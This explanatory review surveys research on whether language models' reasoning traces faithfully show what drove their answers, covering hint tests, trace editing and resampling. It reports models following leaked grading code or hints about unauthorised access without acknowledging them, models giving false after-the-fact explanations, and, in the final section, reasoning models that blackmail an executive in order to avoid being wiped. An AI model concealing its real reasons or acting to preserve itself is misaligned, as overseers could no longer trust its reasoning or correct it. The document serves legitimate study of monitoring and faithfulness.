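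The grader reads the text and gives each step a number from −1 to 1 for its predicted effect. Du and colleagues scored the resulting rankings with a precision-recall measure on which random guessing gets about 0.02. Because the labels come from samples, even a perfect grader would get only about 0.6. The best prompted judge scored about one-ninth of that. Graders trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. The higher scores may partly reflect an easy rule, since the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so frontier models might do better, though larger trained graders did hardly better than small ones.

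The test measures a step's importance, not its correctness. A logically necessary step can have no measured importance if the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. Low scores here therefore don't mean that graders are bad at finding errors.

### What a grade is good for

For some purposes, such as checking a proof, it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer. A grader can also find the first false step in a failed solution, which shows a developer where to look, though that step may not have caused the wrong answer.

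Reading a trace can also suggest why a model gave its answer. A replication study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on...*, includes a medical question about a competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. The researchers added grading code that marked option B, seeking a court-appointed guardian, as correct. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 argued at length for option C, letting her refuse, and ended on C despite noting several times that the code marked B as correct. Its visible response then argued for a guardian and answered B, without mentioning the code.

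Two model judges disagreed about whether the trace in this transcript acknowledged the code's influence. Claude Opus 4.8 said it did, while Claude 3 Opus said it did not and wrongly gave R1's final answer as C. Whether the code changed the answer to B can't be determined from the transcript alone, though a reader may well suspect it did. The obvious check is to ask the question again without the code.

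### Hint tests

A hint test makes this comparison on many questions. The tester asks each question with and without a hint towards some answer h. Call the answer without the hint a₀ and the answer with it a₁. As *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the measure, the tester keeps only the questions where a₀ ≠ h and a₁ = h, and calculates

acknowledgment rate = (kept questions whose trace names the hint as a reason) / (all kept questions)

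In a hint test, the tester changes the question but only grades the trace. Comparing the answers with and without the hint can therefore show that the hint had an effect. The test can't show whether the model used the trace, because the tester leaves the trace as the model wrote it.

Turpin and colleagues established the hint test for large language models in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their reasoning did not mention the added text.

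Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint:

- a user's opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer that the tester had attributed to the model
- a black square beside the right option in ten worked examples, and beside the hinted option in the real question
- metadata containing an answer
- leaked grading code
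- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 41 percent for the unauthorised-access hint. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that both models mentioned hints more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

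A model may switch to the hinted answer by chance. Suppose it ignores the hint and guesses at random among four options. The chance that it first picks another option and then the hinted one is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Nearly a fifth of the questions would count as influenced by the hint, and traces that rightly left it out would count as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues corrected for chance by assuming that such switches spread evenly over the options. The Redwood study points out that this assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it right the next time without using the hint.

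*CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using only wrong hints, on open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly. A model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance when it has no list of options.

Repeated sampling helps too. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with an intervention and 30 times without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates of the behaviour under study. OpenAI used to keep every problem with a positive estimate, but when there is no real effect, about half of the estimates are positive by chance. Keeping only problems with large estimates would exaggerate their effects. The researchers now use 60 percent of the samples to select problems and the rest to measure them. In one evaluation, models had seemed to become harder to monitor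 late in training, but under the new procedure, too few problems showed a real effect for the late results to be worth reporting.

### Results on newer models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described hint tests as no longer workable because recent Claude models rarely used the hints. The Redwood study repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and models from the GPT-5.6 family, and found that all of them still sometimes followed wrong hints. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaked grading code was by far the most effective wrong hint, while a user's opinion had almost no effect. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. But the GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models show only summaries of their reasoning, so the judge may have missed mentions that the summaries left out. An automated research system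 ran the experiments, and the study's author is about 85 percent confident in the basic conclusions.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to about 21 points when any mention of the hint counted as acknowledgement, and to 19 when the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without help.

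An example from Zaman and Srivastava shows why correct hints are hard to grade. Asked which elements lie to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table, a model first wrote that they are metals. With black squares marking the correct option, it wrote that the elements are nonmetals and chose "nonmetals and gases". The new trace is a better derivation, so a grader checking for validity would rate it higher, even though it doesn't mention the squares.

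A model may pick up cues from documents rather than from the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on 5,000 prompts that revealed a person's preference. One scenario gives a cue about the person's politics, then asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

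A judge decided whether each trace included a stated intention to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention. For all 15 models, traces included this statement less often when the cue came through a tool, and also less often when the model had to infer the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and S is the share of those answers whose traces include the statement, then F(1 − S) is the share of all answers that follow the preference without the statement in their traces. For every model, this share was higher when the cue came through a tool, by 0.03 to 0.21.

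The cue may not have caused some of those answers. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring that the model had not committed to a side when there was no cue, but such a model may still have been more likely to choose one side.

They also tested whether the trace helps a monitor detect which answers followed a preference. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the context and the answer, with or without the trace. Adding the trace raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, but had no detectable effect when the cue came through a tool.

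Testers can find omissions without planting anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The researchers attribute this to an unstated bias towards yes or no. The rates reached 13 percent for some production models, but were 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The rates for those two models are much lower than their hint-test results might suggest, although the two tests measure different things.

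### One set of traces, three classifiers

The grading half of a hint test depends heavily on the grader. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with five kinds of misleading hint, and collected the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then graded the same traces:

- a keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", which found acknowledgment in 74.4 percent of cases
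- the same search followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it missed, which gave 82.6 percent
- Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7 percent

The averages hide larger differences between hints. The table compares the second classifier with Sonnet.

| Hint | Cases | Search plus vote | Sonnet | Only search plus vote says yes | Only Sonnet says yes |
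|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Leaked grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

For opinion hints, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5 percent of cases. Given each one's rate of yes labels, they would agree on about 53.7 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

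The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under search plus vote, with 98.9 percent, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 percent under search plus vote and 74.8 percent under Sonnet, compared with the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported. The choice of judge probably explains part of the gap from their figure. When the Redwood researchers graded R1's traces with Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude Opus 4.8, the result was close to 39 percent. They also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and they couldn't explain why.

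In a typical disputed case from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts the trace as faithful because it mentions the hint. Sonnet treats the trace as an independent argument and counts it as unfaithful, because it doesn't present the hint as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them.

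Which reading is better depends on the purpose. The mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present. But the model had given a different answer without the hint. If the hint caused the switch, the trace's denial that it played a role is false, and Sonnet's stricter verdict is right for a reader who wants to know why the model chose B.

The result also depends on which text the grader reads. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), hint-related keywords appeared in the model's thinking but not in its visible answer in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases. They appeared only in the answer in 0.5 percent of cases, and in neither place in 11.8 percent.

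Even a clear acknowledgment of a cue doesn't show that the trace affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave 100 moral dilemmas to Qwen3-1.7B with a cue that each dilemma's author was not in the wrong. The cue raised agreement with that view from 37 to 95 percent, and reduced the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 percent. In the remaining traces, the model could mention the cue and reason about it at length without any step making much difference to the answer.

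### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace can omit the hint and still be faithful. In their view, a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace may be incomplete but accurate about the part of the process it describes. In their own hint tests on three small models, about 80 percent or more of the traces where the hint influenced the answer did not acknowledge it. They then used other methods to retest the traces that did not acknowledge the hint.

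In one retest, they left the hint in the question, replaced the trace with three dots, and called the trace faithful if the answer changed. For Qwen-3-32B, 47 of 65 flagged traces passed on one question set when the hint was black squares, but none of 160 passed on another when the hint was metadata that stated the answer outright. For Llama-3.3-70B, 1 of 471 passed with metadata. These models evidently didn't need a trace to copy an answer from the metadata.

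Another retest trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. A trace passed if forgetting at least one of its steps changed the answer the model gave without writing a trace. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's traces passed in every setting, but none of gemma-3-4b-it's 83 traces passed in one setting. This test shows whether the knowledge in a step matters to the model's direct answer, not whether the model used the written step. It is also lenient, because a longer trace has more steps that could change the answer, and because the training sometimes changed answers to unrelated questions.

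Their mediation analysis, in which they pasted the hinted trace under the unhinted question, is stronger evidence. Besides the effects of a professor's opinion, they found that black-square hints tended to act more through the trace and metadata hints more directly. For Qwen-3-32B, the traces written after metadata hints made the hinted answer less likely. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that traces that omit a hint are often not purely after-the-fact justifications.

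The retests therefore answer the charge that such traces are mere decoration. But like other interventions, they measure reliance, not faithfulness.

To show that many omissions are only incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 traces per question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those acknowledge the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one acknowledgment is

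faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For gemma-3-4b-it with the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. With metadata or black squares, it barely rose for most models. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise, and the contrast between hints, as evidence against the view that models are only occasionally faithful.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because different rates of acknowledgment are enough to explain the contrast. By its formula, faithful@k can never fall as k grows. At k = 16, a model that acknowledged the hint at random in 13 percent of its traces would score 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, while a model that almost never acknowledged it would stay near zero. Also, someone reading a trace usually has only one to read.

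Part of the dispute is over what "unfaithful" means. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* treats incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava keep the two apart. The practical question is which omissions mislead a reader. In a harmless example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, which any reader can fill in.

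An omitted hint is different because it can mislead readers about what the model would answer without the hint. In another of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model correctly says that a computer needs a closed electrical path. After a metadata hint, it writes that the path must be unobstructed and therefore "open", without mentioning the hint. The model may have used those words to reach its answer, and a reader could predict the answer from them. But the reader would also expect the model to answer "open" without the hint, when it answered "closed".

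## Editing the text of a trace

Lanham and colleagues altered the trace in four ways while keeping the question the same, unlike a hint test, which alters the question. They designed each change to rule out one way a trace could accompany an answer without explaining it. They ran most of the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampling 100 traces per question. The traces averaged only four sentences.

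### The four original tests

Truncation tests for post-hoc reasoning, in which the answer is settled before the model writes the trace. The researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer immediately each time. If a model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a five-sentence trace as after all five, the last four did not change it.

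They summarised the results as an area over the curve (AOC). Let x be the fraction of the trace the model has seen, and s(x) the share of answers that match the answer after the full trace. Then

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ s(x) dx

Suppose a four-sentence trace gives shares of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 as the sentences are added. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is about 0.74, so the AOC is about 0.26. A score of 0 means cutting the trace never changed the answer. The highest realistic score is well below 1, because a model that guessed among five options until the end would still match its final answer about a fifth of the time.

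The second test checks the same explanation by planting a mistake in the trace. Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model wrote the rest of the trace from there before answering. The AOC is calculated the same way, except that x is now the position of the mistake.

| Questions | AOC, truncation | AOC, planted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy gain from trace (points) |
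|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | +0.8 |

On ARC Easy, the model got 96 percent of the questions right without a trace, so there was little for a trace to change. On AQuA, the full trace changed more than 60 percent of its answers. But a trace can change many answers without improving overall accuracy, as on LogiQA, or while lowering it, as on HellaSwag.

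Planted mistakes scored higher than truncation on all eight sets. One reason may be that a wrong step pushes the model towards a different answer, while a cut only leaves it with less text. Another may be noise, since the researchers sampled a new continuation after planting a mistake, and it could have ended in a different answer even without the mistake. The scores do not subtract a placebo rate, so much of the 0.07 on ARC Easy could be chance.

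Paraphrasing tests for encoded reasoning, in which the model hides useful information in its choice of words. A language model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of each trace, and the tested model continued from there. The researchers left the end alone because it usually states the answer, which any paraphrase would preserve. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the traces probably didn't come from their exact wording. However, the test would miss a code in the numbers, like the add-ten code in the earlier example, because a paraphrase doesn't change them.

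Replacing a trace with filler tokens tests whether the trace helps only by giving the model more computation, whatever the words say. The researchers replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise, and on two question sets it fell slightly. So extra tokens alone did not help this model, though it might still have done reasoning it did not state while writing meaningful words. Researchers have since tested filler tokens on newer models.

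Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often the full trace changed the answer. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and each model changed its answers less often on easier problems. Models seem to rely on traces most for problems they can solve only with a trace. The scores in the table therefore describe one 2023 model and can't be assumed to hold for a current one, which may solve algebra problems as easily as that model solved school science questions.

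### Cuts and planted errors in newer models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, cut reasoning traces short to test whether models keep writing after they have settled on an answer. For eight open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, they used each model's internal values to estimate the probability of the correct answer at every step, and looked for steps where this estimate had stopped changing although the text continued. When they cut the trace at such a step and asked for an answer, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same trace at random, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut it one or two steps away.

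Li and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the later text contributes nothing to the answer. But of the steps that qualified, they picked the one with the highest estimated probability of the correct answer. A model should answer more accurately when cut off there than elsewhere, whether or not the rest of the trace contributes. Cutting there beat neighbouring cuts by 8.0 points on a set of logical ordering puzzles, but it gave no advantage on competition mathematics or graduate-level science, where the model may still have been working out the answer.

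In a second test, they replaced one step with text of the same length from another question's trace and kept the rest. At the selected steps, this lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, compared with about 2 points at other steps. They conclude that the models actively ignored the selected steps. However, the average combines large effects in opposite directions. The replacement raised accuracy by 9.7 points on puzzles about tracking swapped objects and lowered it by 8.8 on a set of formal deductions, which would be unlikely if the models ignored the text. The small effect at other steps is also weak evidence that those steps didn't affect the answer, because the later steps were still available to the model.

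Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted whole arguments instead of single mistakes. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models and counted only cases where the planted argument disagreed with the model's original reasoning. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

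- Its original output was consistent from reasoning to answer.
- Its output after the planted argument was consistent too, with an explanation for any change of position.
- Its reasoning or its answer ended in a different position from the original.

Overall, 49.7 percent of cases failed. Qwen3-32B passed in 73.3 percent of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 27.5 percent. Average pass rates were lowest for code (24 percent) and mathematics (28 percent) and highest for legal questions (70 percent).

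Most failures violated the second condition. In a typical silent correction, the trace goes from the flawed argument to a different answer with no mention of the error. Someone monitoring the model could not tell from that trace why the answer changed.

The third condition is harder to defend because a model fails if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, since neither its position nor its answer has changed. On a true-or-false question, almost the only way to pass is to accept the bad argument. A high score can therefore reflect a tendency to accept bad arguments, and some of the low scores on mathematics and code may come from models that catch errors well.

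The same ambiguity affects Han and colleagues' finding about training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) lowered the pass rate from 60.1 to 46.3 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers but not coherent reasoning. It may also teach models to recover from bad starts, which counts as a failure on this test unless the model reaches a different answer.

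### Injecting a reason

In RFEval, a model may reject a planted argument because it can find the correct solution itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* avoids this problem by using requests with no single right answer, such as a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests has an item that the models almost always include, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

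The study has three conditions. In the first, the model reasons and answers normally. In the second, the researchers insert text into the model's thinking that gives a reason for leaving out the expected item, and the model continues from there. The reason is either extreme (Einstein is a human, and "I hate human") or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have exploited his name). In the third, they ask the model why it didn't mention the item, and a judge model checks whether the original model gives the inserted reason as its own.

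| Model | Item included normally | After extreme reason | After plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The injected text reduced how often the item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain such large drops in the intended direction. But the text includes a decision, such as "I should avoid Einstein", as well as a reason. The experiment therefore shows that models follow a decision written in their thinking. This is a weaker finding than showing that they work through the steps of an ordinary trace.

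The disclosure rates also need care, because the researchers seem to have put the follow-up question to all 30,000 responses with an injected reason, including those that still listed the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6 percent of responses after a plausible reason, and those responses had no omission to explain. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4 percent, the rate among those would be about 63 percent instead of 35. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5 to about 7 percent, so the finding that it rarely discloses those still holds.

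When the models didn't disclose the injected reason, they gave others, for example that they had wanted to represent a range of fields. The failure was in this later explanation. The trace contained the injected reason, so someone who read it would have had a better idea of why Einstein was missing than someone who asked the model.

A model's response also depends on where the text is inserted. In a case study, the researchers put the same instruction to leave out Lincoln in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user. When it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model described it as being in "the assistant's think section". The model treated the decision as its own only when the instruction was in the thinking itself. Han and colleagues had the same problem with proprietary models, which often treated a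 flawed argument as something the user had said when it was supplied through the conversation instead of the reasoning. Such a test measures how a model responds to a user's argument rather than whether it relies on its own trace.

### Structured results and agents

A tester can work out the target answer more reliably if the model writes its intermediate results in a fixed format. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a simple rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is their weighted sum. If the researchers flip an item, the rule gives exactly one new grade. The other tasks use checklists for judging claims, database queries for checking statements against tables, and step-by-step records of a program's variables.

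They tested 12 models and recorded how often the answer followed from the model's own structure, how often it followed from an edited one, and how often both held for the same item. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off:

| Task | Follows own structure | Follows edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
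| Claim checklist | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Table query | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Program record | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Somov and colleagues treat the gap between the first and last columns as a sign that a model only appears to use its structure. Across all 12 models, the gap averages about 18 points for rubrics, 24 for checklists and program records, and 7 for table queries. This measure exaggerates the problem, because the last column can never exceed the first. On the rubric task, Qwen3-235B followed edited rubrics as often as its own, 83 percent of the time. If its errors in the two cases were independent, it would follow both in 0.83 × 0.83, or 69 percent, of cases, which is almost exactly the reported figure. Occasional addition mistakes could therefore explain the entire 13-point gap.

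On program records, the model's answers matched its own record 74 percent of the time but matched an edited record only 17 percent of the time. The model could see the program and its input, so it could work out the output without the record. Models could similarly do the claim task without relying on the checklist, since they judged about 82 percent of claims correctly without one.

The researchers then had models pass the structure to a program that applied the rule. In most cases, this cut the gap to less than 3 points. They conclude that much of the gap comes from difficulty in applying the rule, although for program records they think capable models had been bypassing the edited record. The result can't show which explanation is right, because using the program removes both problems. The model only has to copy the structure, and its own opinion about the answer no longer affects the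 result. The program is a practical solution for a doctor or teacher who wants corrections to take effect, but it provides little evidence about how the model answers without it.

Stronger instructions helped less. When told to treat the structure as "the ultimate truth", Qwen3-8B met both conditions more often on rubrics (63 percent, up from 52) but less often on claims (21 percent, down from 31).

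Models also followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. By design, the repairs were on items where the model had made a mistake. Those items were probably harder, so the difference may not mean that people will have trouble correcting a model's work.

In agents, too, the effect of an edit seems to depend on whether the model has another way to reach the answer. In Khanzadeh's tests, reversing a step left the answer much the same in 96 percent of science audits and 92 percent of general-knowledge audits, but in only 20 percent of mathematics audits. An agent can recall that humans are warming the climate, but it usually has to calculate a sum. The exact rates are doubtful, however. Khanzadeh describes 500 queries but reports an overall result for 30 traces, and 30 traces cannot be divided into three groups that would give those percentages.

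### Choices that change the result

The effect of editing a trace can depend more on whether the model must answer at once or may continue than on which model is tested. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two conditions on the same edited traces, using six open models that first write a long passage of thinking and then an explanation with the answer. The researchers added a different conclusion to the end of the thinking, either as a bare statement or with a supporting argument. The model then either wrote its usual explanation or had to answer immediately.

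On difficult science questions, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) was given an argument for a particular answer. It gave that answer 63 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 43 percent when it could explain first. When the answer was stated without an argument, the rates were 40 and 17 percent. The 7-billion version gave the stated answer 77 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 23 percent when it could explain first. On easier factual questions, the differences were mostly smaller and sometimes went the other way.

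In one example, a question about the percentage of people from Tunisia, the researchers changed the end of the thinking to say that the answer was B, 39 percent. The model QwQ answered B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could write an explanation first, it argued that 39 percent was too high and answered A, 24 percent.

If the model must answer immediately after the edit, it has little room to recalculate and may repeat the last conclusion it read. This is the better test of what the trace has already determined. Letting the model continue reasoning is closer to ordinary use, but an unchanged answer is then weaker evidence about the original trace, since the model may have replaced it with new reasoning.

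The tester also chooses whether to delete a step, contradict it, or have the model regenerate it. Suppose the tester deletes "17 × 6 = 102" from a trace for 17 × 6 + 9. The model can work out the step again from the question, so it may rely on the step even if its answer doesn't change. Deleting a step also doesn't imply a different answer for the tester to look for. A contradictory step does, but the model may correct the error. Having the model regenerate the step avoids inserting text it didn't write, but then the tester can't choose the error.

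The wording of a contradiction matters too. Xiong and colleagues inserted steps that relabelled the answer options (the old A became B, for example). They counted a response as faithful if the model adopted the new labels and changed its answer to match, or explicitly rejected them and kept its answer. On the science questions, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model was faithful by this measure in 46 percent of cases when the step read like ordinary reasoning, and in 63 percent when it read like a reconsideration. A test with only one wording could therefore underestimate a model's ability to use a step.

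Inserted text should also stay on topic, since irrelevant steps are the easiest to notice. When Napa and colleagues inserted steps that were relevant but didn't follow from what came before, the models' detection accuracy fell well below chance. They also found no significant difference in how well models detected changes to their own traces and to other models' traces. A trace borrowed from another model may therefore be no easier to recognise as edited, though the model may still use it differently from its own.

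The third choice is what to count. For relabelled options, Xiong and colleagues used a strict criterion, counting only the new answer that the relabelling implied. When they instead inserted an error into the option the model had chosen, they counted any different choice. All six models scored lower under the strict criterion on both sets of questions when the inserted steps read like ordinary reasoning. On factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model scored 24 percent under the strict criterion and 61 percent under the looser one. The edits also differed, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap. When the steps read like reconsiderations, scores were sometimes higher under the strict criterion.

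Even a target answer tells us little when only two answers are possible, because any change of answer then reaches the target. In the table task of Somov and colleagues, every statement is either supported or refuted. The 12 models followed the edited query 48 percent of the time on average, but a model that became confused and guessed would score about the same. On the chemistry and program tasks, where many grades or outputs are possible, a confused model would rarely reach the target by chance.

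## Resampling steps and freezing traces

A hand-made edit may be text the model would never write, and its effect then reveals little about how the model uses the steps it normally writes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. The surest way to get on-policy text is to let the model write it. The tester cuts the trace just before a sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the answers with those the model gives when the sentence stays in.

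### Scoring one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this method to score the sentences of a trace. They took ten hard mathematics questions that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each question, they chose one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. To score a sentence S, they:

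1. sampled 100 continuations from just after S and recorded the answers
2. sampled 100 continuations from just before S, each of which begins with some replacement sentence T
3. discarded the continuations in which T meant much the same as S, and compared the remaining answers with those from the first step.

The score is a KL divergence:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the answer with S in place, A′ is the answer without it, and T ≉ S means the sentences T and S differ in meaning. A small model turned each sentence into a vector. Two sentences counted as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was below the median of 0.8.

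The third step makes a large difference. Suppose a model answers 111 in 95 percent of continuations when "17 × 6 = 102" is in place, and in 60 percent when a step with a different meaning replaces it. If 90 of the 100 replacements just restate the original step, the unfiltered answers include 111 about 91.5 percent of the time, and the divergence is only about 0.01. Removing those 90 raises it to about 0.56. But that leaves ten samples for the estimate, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten. The divergence is infinite if some answer appears without the original step but never with it, unless the tester smooths the counts.

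Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt, or backtrack scored higher on average than calculations and recalled facts. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence, as in the truncation tests, ranked calculations highest instead. A plan changes what the model calculates next, but it may not change the answer the model would give if stopped right after the plan.

One question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit has a leading zero in binary. Its chance of ending with the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it wrote that it would convert the number to decimal first, and the chance jumped. Forcing an immediate answer misses this jump, because at sentence 13 the model had not yet converted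 anything.

The ranking comes from ten questions, though an 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on the same ten. The researchers also chose questions on which the model's answer was uncertain. Du and colleagues, who measured steps similarly but kept restatements, found consequential steps in fewer traces on easier question sets.

Du and colleagues also found that, with its thinking mode on, a small Qwen3 model had a better-than-even chance of reaching the correct answer throughout the trace in 61 percent of responses, compared with 24 percent when the mode was off. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated those chances from continuations that include reasoning. A model that needs its trace but reliably writes a good one would also have a high chance from the start, so low scores for every sentence don't show that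 the trace is unnecessary.

### When a removed idea comes back

If a model doesn't write "17 × 6 = 102" in its first step, it may still write it in its third. *Thought Anchors* doesn't account for this because it checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original. Redundancy among steps also limits what hand edits can show. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps revealed little. The researchers attribute this to the model recovering the answer from the other steps.

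Macar and colleagues resample again wherever the idea returns. They search each new continuation for the sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut the trace at that sentence and resample from there, and they repeat this until nothing similar appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate the importance of sentence i from continuations in which its content never returns:

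importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to have it wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair. Four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers took 20 blackmail traces from each model and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance scores were about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher, although the simpler score from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between kinds of sentence.

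Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the models have the motive. The prompt tells the assistant about the wipe and asks it to consider what its situation implies for its goals, so a wish to survive could affect the decision without the model writing it down. The researchers call their result a null finding and not definitive evidence.

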